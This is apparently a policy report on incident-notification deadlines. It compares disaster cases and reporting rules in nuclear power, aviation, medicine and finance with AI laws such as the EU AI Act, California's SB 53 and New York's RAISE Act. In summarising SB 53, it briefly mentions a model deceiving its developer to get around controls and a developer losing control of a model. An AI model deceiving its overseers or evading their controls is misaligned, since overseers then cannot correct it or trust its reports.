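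According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report, engineers then made three separate requests for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, which military satellites or telescopes might have supplied. Managers wanted to know whether the pictures were a mandatory requirement. To show that they were, the engineers needed evidence of serious damage, and the pictures were the best way to get it. The mission's managers dropped the requests on 22 January. In the board's view, NASA had reversed its usual burden of proof by requiring engineers to prove the shuttle unsafe.

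The news also became milder as it moved up. The engineers estimated the damage with a computer model, but the foam had about 400 times the volume of the debris NASA had used to test the model. Their presentation included doubts about the result, but the summary that reached the mission's managers on 24 January gave the reassuring conclusion and few of the doubts. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal to seek pictures wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He didn't send it to the managers, and later said he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command.

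Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The board thought a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early in the flight.

A notify-first rule would have changed little here, since the managers knew about the strike within days. They needed to treat an uncertain report as a reason to find out more. An AI company could build that into the notice. Engineers would state what they need to settle the question, such as access to restricted conversation logs, and a leader would have to grant it or refuse in writing, so that there is a record of who refused.

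### What US law already requires

US law does not generally require staff to tell executives about harm within a set number of hours. But securities rules do require public companies to have procedures, called disclosure controls, for getting important facts to the people who speak for the company. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has punished companies for weak controls even when nobody lied.

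First American, a title insurance company, learned from a journalist on 24 May 2019 that one of its systems had exposed more than 800 million document images, some containing Social Security numbers. It issued a statement that evening and made a filing with the SEC four days later. According to the SEC's order of June 2021, the executives responsible for those statements did not know that the company's security staff had found the flaw in January and failed to fix it on time. First American paid a $487,616 penalty.

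Blackbaud, which sells software to charities and schools, had a similar problem. In July 2020 it announced that hackers had broken into its systems but had not obtained donors' bank details or Social Security numbers. Within days, its technology and customer-relations staff learned that the hackers had taken some of both. They didn't tell the executives in charge of disclosure, and a company filing in August left the information out. Blackbaud corrected the record at the end of September. It paid $3 million under a March 2023 SEC order. Both companies settled without admitting or denying the findings.

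In both cases executives heard promptly that something was wrong. First American's executives lacked the history of the flaw, and Blackbaud's lacked an update. A company that sends one early notice and then nothing more until the investigation ends could fail in the same way, so a notify-first rule also needs to require important updates to what leaders have already heard.

These rules exist to protect investors, so they would probably not cover an incident in which a chatbot injured a few users without affecting the company's finances. They also do not apply to every private company.

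Company law in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, deals more directly with safety. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose from a 2015 listeria outbreak in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream that killed three people. A shareholder alleged that managers had received repeated warnings about contamination and that the board had no committee, schedule or other regular process for hearing about food safety. The state's Supreme Court let the case proceed. It held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a board-level system for monitoring a company's central safety risks, and that relying on managers to mention problems when they saw fit was not enough.

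The court ruled before trial, so it had to assume that the shareholder's allegations were true. A board can also meet this duty with a modest system, even one that works badly. But a Delaware company that sells an AI model for medical advice would have trouble arguing that dangerous advice was a side issue. In 2023 another Delaware court held, in a case about McDonald's, that executives as well as directors have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting warning signs upwards.

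### Would a deadline have helped?

These cases are weak evidence that failing to tell senior leaders causes disasters, because investigators studied them only after they ended badly. Suppose engineers at a large manufacturer find 1,000 faults a year and tell senior leaders about 50 of them. If one of the 1,000 later kills someone, and it was as likely as any other to be reported, there is a 95 per cent chance that leaders had not heard of it, even if telling them would have made no difference. A fair test would compare similar faults that leaders did and did not hear about early, and none of the studies above does so.

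This objection doesn't apply to the experiments on bad news or to Edmondson's comparison of hospital units, because nobody chose them on the grounds that a disaster had happened. They make it likely that people hold back or soften bad news, but they can't show how much harm this does in a company.

The cases are better evidence about what a deadline could and couldn't fix. The table gives a judgement on each, assuming a notify-first rule.

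| Case | What kept the news from leaders, or from having an effect | Would the rule have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| GM, 2004 to about 2009 | Engineers thought stalling was a nuisance | Probably not |
| GM, 2012 to 2014 | Staff wanted a full explanation before a recall | Probably, by up to 20 months |
| Boeing, 2017 | Experts judged the missing alert harmless | Probably not |
| Columbia, 2003 | Managers knew of the strike but wanted proof of danger | No |
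| First American, 2019 | Nobody told executives about an earlier finding | Only if staff had treated the flaw as harmful in January |
| Blackbaud, 2020 | Nobody passed on a correction | Only if the rule also covered updates |

The one "probably" needs a qualification, because the law already gave GM five working days to tell the regulator once it determined that a safety defect existed. Staff put off that formal decision by keeping the investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process. If GM's internal rule had also started from a formal finding, the same people could have delayed the notice to their leaders in the same way. A rule that started from the first credible report of failing airbags would have been harder to avoid, though a manager could still have disputed whether a report was credible.

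The early GM years and the Boeing case call for a different remedy. Engineers can't report a danger they don't recognise, so the trigger has to be something they can observe without first judging its importance. The trigger "a moving car loses power" would have applied to the Cobalt in 2004, and "a safety warning does not work on most of the fleet" would have applied to Boeing's alert if someone had classed it as a safety warning. For an AI product, the trigger might be any reproduced reply that recommends a dangerous dose, however likely or unlikely the engineer thinks it is that a user will follow it. Even triggers like these work badly for harms that show up only across many decisions, as they did in Robodebt, Australia's unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare payments.

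Broad triggers also cover events that don't matter to senior leaders. Cars lose power for many harmless reasons, including an empty tank, as Barra pointed out to Congress. A rule that sent every stall to the chief executive would make the Cobalt reports hard to pick out, and someone lower down would have to start choosing which reports to pass on.

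## How soon must harm be reported in aviation, nuclear power, medicine, finance and cybersecurity?

Regulators in older industries require companies to report certain events within deadlines that range from minutes to 15 days. In all these fields, a company can make its first report before it has established the cause, and a fuller account usually follows weeks or months later. But several deadlines are counted only from when the company itself decides that an event was serious, which leaves it some room to investigate first.

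The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data in the European Union. NIS2 is an EU directive on the cybersecurity of important services such as energy and hospitals, and DORA is an EU regulation on computer failures in finance. The years in the table are when the rules were adopted.

| Rule | What starts the clock | First deadline | What the first report must contain | Full account |
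|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear emergencies, US | Readings that cross a preset level | 15 minutes to declare, then at most 1 hour to tell the federal regulator | The class of emergency | 60 days after discovery, if the event requires a written report |
| Other nuclear events, US | A listed event, such as an automatic shutdown | 1, 4 or 8 hours | The category of event | As above |
| Air accidents and listed serious incidents, US | The event | Immediately | Aircraft, place, time, casualties and damage, so far as known | Operator's form within 10 days of an accident |
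| Air safety occurrences, EU (2014) | Awareness | 72 hours for staff, 72 hours for the organisation | Date, place, type of event and a short account | Normally 3 months, if analysis finds a risk |
| Medicines on sale, US | Receipt of a report of a serious, unexpected reaction | 15 days | Four basic facts | Follow-up within 15 days of new information |
| Medicines in trials, US | Receipt of the information for deaths and threats to life; otherwise a decision that the event qualifies | 7 or 15 days | The reaction and the evidence linking it to the drug | As information arrives |
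| Medical devices, EU (2017) | Awareness | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on gravity | May be incomplete | After the investigation |
| Personal data, GDPR (2016) | Awareness | 72 hours | Nature of the breach, rough numbers, likely effects, response | In stages, with no fixed date |
| Important services, NIS2 (2022) | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours | Whether it may be malicious or cross borders | Update at 72 hours, final report a month later |
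| Finance, DORA (2022) | Classification as a major incident | 4 hours, normally within 24 hours of awareness | What happened and which thresholds it met | Update 72 hours later, final report a month after that |
| Banks, US (2021) | The bank's decision that the incident qualifies | 36 hours | No set content | None |
| Listed companies, SEC (2023) | The company's decision that a cyber incident is material | 4 business days | Nature, scope, timing and likely effects | Amendment within 4 business days of settling a missing point |
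| Network operators, China (2025) | A cyber incident above the lowest grade | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 for most others | The system, the event, the harm and the response; the cause can follow | 30 days after the response ends |

Suppose these deadlines applied to the medication example and ran from 13:00 on Monday, when the engineer reproduces the fault. An eight-hour rule would require a report by 21:00 that evening, NIS2's 24-hour rule by 13:00 on Tuesday, and the American bank rule by 01:00 on Wednesday. Engineers find the cause at 13:00 on Wednesday, after all three deadlines. A 72-hour deadline like the GDPR's would expire a day later, so a company could investigate first and still comply.

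Air crashes and drug reactions usually take far longer to explain, so even a deadline of 3 or 15 days falls well before the cause is known. Copying another industry's deadline therefore makes little sense. An AI company that can diagnose most faults in two days needs a deadline much shorter than that if leaders are to be told before the diagnosis.

### Nuclear power

Emergency plans at American nuclear plants list measurable conditions, called emergency action levels, and tie each one to a class of emergency. Appendix E to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reactor rules requires a plant to be able to assess and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the first indications that it has crossed one of these levels. Operators may not treat the 15 minutes as a grace period to repair the fault and avoid the declaration. The plant must also be able to alert state and local authorities within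 15 minutes of declaring the emergency.

Operators can observe the conditions without explaining them. At 02:09 on 23 February 2026, the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey lost its outside power supply, and the reactor shut down automatically. All the emergency generators started as they should, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 24, 2026*, but the plant still declared an "unusual event", the lowest class of emergency, because it had to report the loss of outside power whatever the cause.

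*Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), sets the deadlines for telling the NRC itself. A plant must report an emergency within an hour of declaring it. It has four hours to report an automatic shutdown of a running reactor, or any health or safety matter on which it plans a news release. It has eight hours to report that its main safety barriers have seriously degraded, or that a fault could have stopped an essential safety system from working.

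Some of these triggers let staff report an event without making a difficult judgement. At 09:30 on 21 October 2025, a worker at one plant fell into a flooded reactor cavity and swallowed some of the water, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for October 21, 2025*. At 16:32 the plant sent the worker off site for medical attention, with some contamination still in their hair. The plant reported the event because it had sent a contaminated person out for treatment, so nobody had to estimate the dose first. However, this meant the eight-hour reporting period didn't start until seven hours after the fall.

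The first call to the NRC can be very short, but it must identify the class of emergency or the category of event. While the event continues, the plant must immediately report any worsening, the results of its assessments and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". A rule requiring investigation before notice would hold back this last kind of information. A written report follows within 60 days of discovery, and the eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires it to give the cause of each failure only "if known".

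Plants report before they finish their analysis, so some notices turn out to be unnecessary, and plants can retract them. At 12:50 on 12 November 2025, a valve failed to open at Fermi 2 in Michigan while staff were testing a system that pumps water into the reactor at high pressure in an accident. At 19:14, about six and a half hours later, the plant told the NRC that the system might have been unable to do its job and that it was still investigating. Further analysis showed that the pump would have worked with the valve stuck shut. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for December 31, 2025* records that the plant retracted the notice on 30 December, 48 days after giving it and 12 days before a written report would have been due.

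An investigate-first rule would have spared the NRC that notice, but the NRC would then not have known that for up to 48 days nobody could be sure an important safety system worked. During that time the plant treated the system as out of service, and followed the operating restrictions that apply in that case, until analysis showed this was unnecessary.

An incident at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee offers less support for fast reporting. On 17 November 2025 someone left open a door that helps protect the control room from contaminated air. Staff shut it two minutes later. The plant notified the NRC nearly seven hours after that, then retracted the notice on 6 January, after engineers had worked out that the door would have had to stay open longer to matter. A faster notice could not have reduced the danger, because it had passed before anyone could have reported it.

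Some retracted reports describe real events, so counting every retraction as a false alarm would be a mistake. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for January 07, 2026*, which records the Sequoyah case, also covers Callaway in Missouri. False signals there started a backup water system on 12 November 2025. Water from the emergency cooling supply entered the steam generators, and the plant had to shut down. Callaway reported the event, retracted the report, and reported it again 55 days after the event under a different rule, this time giving an intermittently failing power supply as the probable cause. The eight-hour rule covers only safety systems that start on a valid signal, which presumably explains the retraction.

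The regulator also does not have to accept a retraction at once. In February 2026 another plant withdrew its claim that an emergency cooling system had lost its safety function, but kept the rest of the notice, which concerned the start of its emergency power supply (NRC, *Event Notification Report for February 13, 2026*). NRC staff had not yet validated the plant's new conclusion when they assessed the event, so they used the more serious version.

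The system depends on plants being able to withdraw a report later without disgrace. It also produces notices that the NRC may not need, and in September 2026 the commission proposed new requirements for non-emergency reports (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

### Aviation

An American aircraft operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, immediately after an accident or certain serious incidents. Section 830.5 of the board's rules lists these incidents, which include a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls and the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays. Crews can recognise all three without knowing the cause. The operator needs to report the weather, the damage and the nature of the accident only as far as it knows them.

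The same rules require the operator to preserve the wreckage and records until the board takes them over. An AI company could similarly set up its notices to leaders so that sending one automatically stops the deletion of relevant conversation logs. Staff would then not have to wait for a senior person to decide whether to keep the logs.

The European rule, Regulation 376/2014, comes closer to governing notice inside a company. Pilots, maintenance engineers, air traffic controllers and certain other staff must report listed occurrences within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, normally to their employer. The organisation then has 72 hours from when it becomes aware to tell the national authority. Nearly six days could therefore lawfully pass between a pilot noticing a fault and the authority learning of it.

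Staff send these reports to people the employer has appointed to handle them independently, and the regulation does not require anyone to tell the chief executive. The employer may not penalise staff for what they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or a severe and obvious disregard of risk. This protection addresses the fear that kept some employees quiet at General Motors, but it can't help when an engineer thinks the fault is harmless.

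In the United States, NASA collects confidential aviation safety reports through a separate channel on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The people who read the reports therefore work for a different agency from the one that can suspend a pilot's licence. A large AI company could similarly have staff report near misses to a team outside the product's management, although that team and the product's managers would still answer to the same chief executive.

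Official investigations follow a slower schedule, set by Annex 13 to the convention that governs international civil aviation. The country leading the investigation should send a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within 12 months if it can. If it can't, it should issue an interim statement on each anniversary. Gomez and colleagues point out that Annex 13 also covers near misses. Its stated aim is prevention rather than blame.

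A careful preliminary report can still mislead people. Indian investigators published one 30 days after the Air India crash at Ahmedabad in June 2025, which killed 260 people. They reported that the fuel switches for both engines had moved to the cut-off position seconds after take-off, but did not explain why. Commentators soon argued about which pilot was responsible. Similarly, if an executive notice mentions a recent software update, leaders may assume the update caused the incident unless the writer states that the cause has not been established.

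### Medicine

When a doctor tells a drug company that a patient had liver failure after taking its medicine, the company can rarely tell whether the medicine was responsible, because the patient was already ill and may have been taking several other drugs. Regulators therefore ask for very little at first. Under international guidelines, a report is valid if it has an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect medicine and an adverse event.

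For medicines already on sale, the American rules define an adverse event as one associated with the drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related". A company has 15 calendar days to report an event that is both serious and unexpected (not listed in the drug's labelling). Filing the report does not count as an admission that the drug caused the harm. This helps with a worry familiar to lawyers in any industry, that an early written notice will later be read as a confession.

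Clinical trials require more thought before a report goes to the regulator, because participants are often very sick and many would deteriorate anyway. An American sponsor must find evidence suggesting a causal link before it reports an event. It then has 15 days from when it determines that the event qualifies. For an unexpected death or threat to life that may be due to the drug, it has 7 days from when it first received the information. The sponsor can therefore take some time to assess milder cases before the deadline starts running, but not the gravest ones.

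Doctors who run the trial follow a stricter rule. They must tell the sponsor about a serious adverse event immediately, whether or not they think the drug caused it, and add their own view of the cause. The sponsor, which can compare patients across many hospitals, then assesses the reports. The same division of labour would suit AI complaints, because an employee who reads one complaint can't tell whether 50 colleagues have read similar ones.

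Medical device makers in Europe generally have 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. Under the 2017 regulation, a manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it by the same deadline, but may send an incomplete report first, so an unresolved question about the cause can't extend the deadline. PagerDuty's advice to pick the higher of two severity levels similarly favors the more cautious option when there is doubt.

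In public health, the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require countries to notify the organisation of certain diseases, including smallpox and SARS, even if there is only one case. Gomez and colleagues use this as a model for AI, with a short list of events that must be reported to senior leaders immediately, even if no harm has followed. This approach works best for events that are rare and easy to recognise, like a case of smallpox, and less well for common ones, like a bad answer from a chatbot.

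### Cybersecurity and finance

Cybersecurity rules set some of the shortest deadlines in the table and give companies the most discretion over when the reporting period begins.

China's rules, in force since November 2025, require operators of critical infrastructure to report an incident above the lowest grade within one hour. Most other operators outside government have four hours. An operator that can't determine the cause or how the incident is likely to develop in that time can send the basic facts and add the rest later. For the most serious incidents involving critical infrastructure, the authority that receives the report has another half hour to pass it to the national level.

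NIS2 requires only a warning within the first 24 hours, indicating whether the company suspects a malicious act or effects in other countries. By 72 hours, the company must add a first assessment of severity. The final report, due a month after that, covers the probable root cause. This is the clearest example of a common design in which the information due at each deadline is what a competent team could reasonably have by then.

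DORA uses a similar sequence but starts with classification. A bank or insurer first decides whether an incident is major, using thresholds that Gomez and colleagues summarise as more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in two or more EU countries, or costs above €100,000. It must then report within four hours of that decision, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. If an incident looks minor on the first day but crosses the thresholds on the third, the firm has four hours from reclassifying it to report.

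The GDPR's 72-hour reporting period starts when a company becomes "aware" of a breach, which European data protection authorities interpret as being reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised. A company that receives a tip can investigate briefly before it counts as aware. This resembles triage with a time limit, except that the limit is not a fixed number of hours. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72 hours to 96.

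American rules leave more to the company's judgement. Banks must tell their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer incident has occurred. The draft rule started the clock when a bank believed "in good faith" that it had such an incident. The final version requires a determination, which allows more time to check. Under the SEC's 2023 rule, a listed company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would think it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay, but the rule sets no fixed number of days for it.

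These allowances are reasonable because a listed company's announcement can move its share price, and a mistaken one can cost investors money before the company can correct it. A notice inside the company has no such effect. The time the SEC gives companies to assess an incident is therefore a poor reason to delay telling the chief executive, whose judgement the company may need to complete the assessment.

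When a reporting deadline starts with a company's own decision, staff can delay it by putting off that decision. At General Motors, staff postponed the formal finding that would have started a five-day deadline. The nuclear rule guards against this by starting its 15-minute deadline from instrument readings. The European device rule does so by starting its deadline from awareness and not allowing uncertainty as an excuse. Both are better models than the SEC's rule for an AI company that wants a notify-first rule its own staff can't stretch.

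### Who inside the company has to know?

All of these rules govern reports to people outside the company. They affect senior leaders indirectly, and the effect varies.

A nuclear plant has someone on every shift with the authority to declare an emergency alone. The control room can therefore notify the state, the county and the NRC before anyone tells the company's chief executive. A strict external deadline does not necessarily mean that executives are told early. Companies can also meet it by giving junior staff the authority to speak for them, which may be better if the aim is speed.

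The SEC's rule, by contrast, starts its four-day clock when a company decides that an incident is material. That decision usually takes lawyers and senior finance staff, so the clock is unlikely to start until someone tells them. Security staff who don't report a breach internally therefore delay the start of the clock as well as the notice, and First American shows that this can happen without intent to deceive.

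Drug and device regulators avoid this problem by treating the company as knowing what its employees know. Under European guidance, the clock for a drug report starts when any of the company's personnel, including sales representatives and contractors, receives the minimum information for a report. For most reports, American device rules similarly treat a manufacturer as aware once any employee is aware. Companies in these industries therefore have a strong reason to train everyone to pass such news on within a day or so, but the news goes to a safety department and may not reach senior leaders.

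Unlike the other rules, DORA explicitly requires firms to tell their leaders. Financial firms must report at least their major computer incidents to senior management and inform the board, explaining the impact and the response. DORA sets no deadline in hours for this, so although a firm must tell its regulator within four hours of classifying an incident, it can apparently decide how soon to tell its board. Few executives would tolerate learning about a major incident from the regulator, so firms probably tell their leaders by the regulator's deadline too.

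### What carries over to AI

The four-part test for a drug report is probably the most useful rule to borrow. A complaint about a chatbot could count as valid once it identifies a conversation, a person reporting it, the product and its version, and a reply that could have caused harm. In the medication example, staff could confirm all four by 11:30, an hour and a half before the engineer reproduces the fault. A valid complaint could start the time limit on triage, but it need not go straight to the chief executive.

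A company could also copy the form of the nuclear notice. The first message would give the category of event, what staff have observed, what they don't understand, and when the next update will come. If the report proves mistaken, the same people would send a retraction with the reason, and the company would keep the original notice on file with it.

Other features transfer poorly to AI. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers of the most capable AI systems tell a government agency about security-related incidents within 24 hours of discovery. He argues for using nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research as templates on the grounds that a disaster in each field could kill thousands of people in a short time. That supports taking AI incidents as seriously, but it does not show that an AI company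 could recognise one as readily as control room staff recognise a loss of power. If the company discovers an incident late, a 24-hour deadline that runs from discovery will still produce a late report.

Nuclear operators also see most of what happens in their plants, and airlines seldom overlook a crash. Gomez and colleagues observe that AI developers, by contrast, often see the risky output but not the injury that follows, while a hospital or a family may see the injury and know nothing about the output. If another firm has built the developer's model into its own product, complaints may go to that firm. European data law requires a contractor that handles data for another company to tell that company about a breach without undue delay. AI developers could partly remedy the problem by writing a similar duty into contracts with their business customers.

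The NRC's list of reportable events is usable because operators share a precise vocabulary for a reactor's condition, but AI companies have no comparable vocabulary for emotional dependence or dangerous advice. Gomez and colleagues conclude that agreed definitions and data must come before reliable triggers. This seems right for comparing companies, but too demanding for a single company's internal rule. The NRC has amended its immediate notification rule more than ten times since issuing it in 1983. An AI company can also begin with an imperfect list and correct it, and can do so much faster than a federal agency because a badly drafted trigger leads to some unnecessary messages rather than a legal dispute.

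Ortega proposes that, before releasing a system, the developer write down its claims about why the system does not threaten national security, with the evidence for each. An incident would then be any event that weakens one of those claims, so reporting could begin without a universal definition. This would work for ordinary harms too. If a company has claimed that its assistant never tells users to change a prescribed dose, one confirmed reply that does so would be enough to trigger a notice, without any debate about severity.

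Most honest claims about a language model will be about rates, however, and no single reply can refute those. Finance is a better guide here than nuclear power. Banks expect some fraud every day, and they escalate when losses exceed a tolerance set in advance. DORA also requires firms to add together related incidents with the same root cause, so that a series of small failures can count as a major one. Grouping incidents by cause can delay notice, because staff must first have some idea of the cause. An AI company would do better to group complaints by what users saw, such as wrong doses, and look for the causes later.

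A tolerance has to be set against a baseline. If the company in the medication example had been sampling replies before Monday's update, it could see that a rate of 1 dangerous reply in 2,000 was new. Without that record, people would respond to the first complaints by arguing about whether the assistant had always been this bad.

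## What do AI laws and AI companies require now?

The AI reporting laws in force in December 2026 don't cover most of the harm that AI systems do to ordinary users. Where a law applies, it usually gives the company several days to tell a regulator and lets the company decide when to tell its own executives. In the medication example, where engineers need two days to find the cause, a company could comply with nearly all of these rules without telling its leaders anything until the cause was found.

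In the table, a general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What starts the clock | First deadline | Does it cover harm to one ordinary user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Applies on paper, but probably has no effect until December 2027 | Awareness of a serious incident; a likely causal link requires an immediate report | 2, 10 or 15 days | Yes, if the harm is serious and the system is "high-risk" |
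| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | In force for companies that signed it | Awareness that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Yes, if the harm is serious |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Discovery of a "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Rarely |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Belief or decision that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Rarely |
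| US crash-reporting order | In force, loosened in 2025 | Notice of a crash | 5 days for serious crashes | Yes, whatever the cause |
| OpenAI's misalignment framework | Voluntary | An employee's report, followed by a review | 6 or 12 business days to publish | No, it concerns model behaviour |

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include tools that sort job applicants or assess credit, and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Article 73 requires providers of these systems to report serious incidents to a national regulator, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,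 a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

A provider must report a serious incident immediately once it establishes that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely. Even if it has established neither, it must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

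As with the European rule for medical devices, an unfinished investigation doesn't stop the 15 days from running. A company could still argue that it knew about an injury but not that the injury was a "serious incident" under the act. The European Commission's draft reporting form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), would make that argument easier to examine. It has separate boxes for the dates when the company detected the incident and when it realised the incident was reportable. If those dates were six weeks apart, a regulator would know to ask about the delay. General Motors' "offline" investigation depended on nobody outside the company seeing such a gap.

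The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists one aim of the reporting duty as giving authorities an early warning system for spotting harmful patterns. Providers should send an initial report if the facts are still unclear within the two-day window, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, a summary of the draft by the law firm Freshfields.

Article 73 also requires notice before one kind of investigation. The provider must investigate without delay after reporting, but until it informs the authorities, it may not investigate in any way that alters the system and could affect a later assessment of the cause. An engineer who wanted to retrain a model to test a theory about the fault would therefore need to know whether the company had reported yet. In a large company, that question would probably go to the legal department, so some senior people would hear about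 the incident early in the investigation.

It is less clear when these requirements start. In July 2026 the EU delayed the high-risk rules, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones the rules for listed uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 73 was not postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the timetable also postpones the test for whether a system is high-risk, and until that test applies, it is hard to identify any company that Article 73 binds.

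Some systems may be exempt for much longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a listed system on the market before December 2027 has to comply only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a company launched a hiring tool in 2026 and never substantially modified it, the tool might never come under the reporting duty.

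The medication assistant probably wouldn't be covered even after 2027. The act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose, and a general assistant that answers questions about medicines has none of the listed purposes. A product sold to manage patients' prescriptions would be different, because it would probably count as a medical device. Discrimination can also count as a serious incident. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example, although the draft guidance limits such reports to serious violations that affect many people.

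### The code for general-purpose models

A separate part of the act, Article 55, covers companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. It requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they are following the act.

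A signatory's reporting deadline depends on the harm: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health, rights, property or the environment. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough to trigger the 2-day rule, and that the 15 days run from when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the company must follow its first report with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must include a root-cause analysis, which can hardly be ready within 2 days.

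This code comes closer than any other AI rule in force to covering the medication example. Suppose a user goes to hospital after changing a dose on the assistant's advice, and the family sends the company the conversation at 13:00 on Tuesday. The company now knows of a serious injury and of its model's involvement, so it has 15 days to report. Engineers find the cause on Wednesday, two weeks before the report is due. The company could therefore meet the deadline without telling its chief executive until the investigation is over.

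If no family writes in, the company may not learn of any injuries and so have nothing to report, even if the assistant gives 1,000 dangerous replies a day. To narrow this gap, the code requires signatories to watch media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and business customers a clear way to report incidents. That should bring in more cases, but each would still start as a report of harm already done.

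The code also requires providers to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing risk, owning it, monitoring it, and checking that the other arrangements work. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), people with these responsibilities must also get adequate resources, including access to information. A risk owner could therefore reasonably expect the company to tell them about a serious incident, but the code sets no limit in hours for doing so.

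In November 2026, the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Executives who have to answer such questions have a strong reason to want early notice of incidents, whatever the code requires.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which are trained with more than a set, very large amount of computing. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report must give the date, a short plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the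 company's internal use of a model, but it doesn't have to explain why the model misbehaved.

The definition is where most incidents drop out. An event qualifies if

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which broadly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
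- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury; or
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Bad medical advice that killed one user would probably not qualify. The company would not have lost control of its model in the sense the law seems to intend, and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. So the 24-hour deadline, the shortest in any of these AI laws, would probably not apply to the most obvious kind of harm to users.

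SB 53 requires large developers to give certain safety staff an anonymous way to report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The company must share these reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report that arrived the day after one quarterly briefing could wait almost three months for the next. Quarterly briefings are a reasonable way to check that reports aren't disappearing, but they are too slow to stop harm. The law allows a company to pass on urgent reports the same day, and a sensible company would do so.

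New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of an incident closely follows California's, but its deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. Under the bill that legislators passed in 2025, the clock started when a developer learned of an incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The governor's office said that under the agreed version, the clock starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred. This difference could matter more than the number of hours, because the second wording, like the American bank rule, might let a developer investigate until it is sure before the clock starts.

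### Crashes of automated vehicles

The US order on automated vehicles shows that a law can require reports of ordinary harm without requiring anyone to identify the cause. Under the order, issued in 2021 by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, whether or not it was at fault. For example, they may have to report a crash in which another driver hits a driverless car from behind while it is stopped at a red light.

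The reporting deadline is counted from when the company has notice of the crash, which can come from a customer complaint or a news story as well as from the car. Until June 2025, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and send an update on the tenth day. The amended order allows five days for the report. Companies must report minor crashes of driverless vehicles monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

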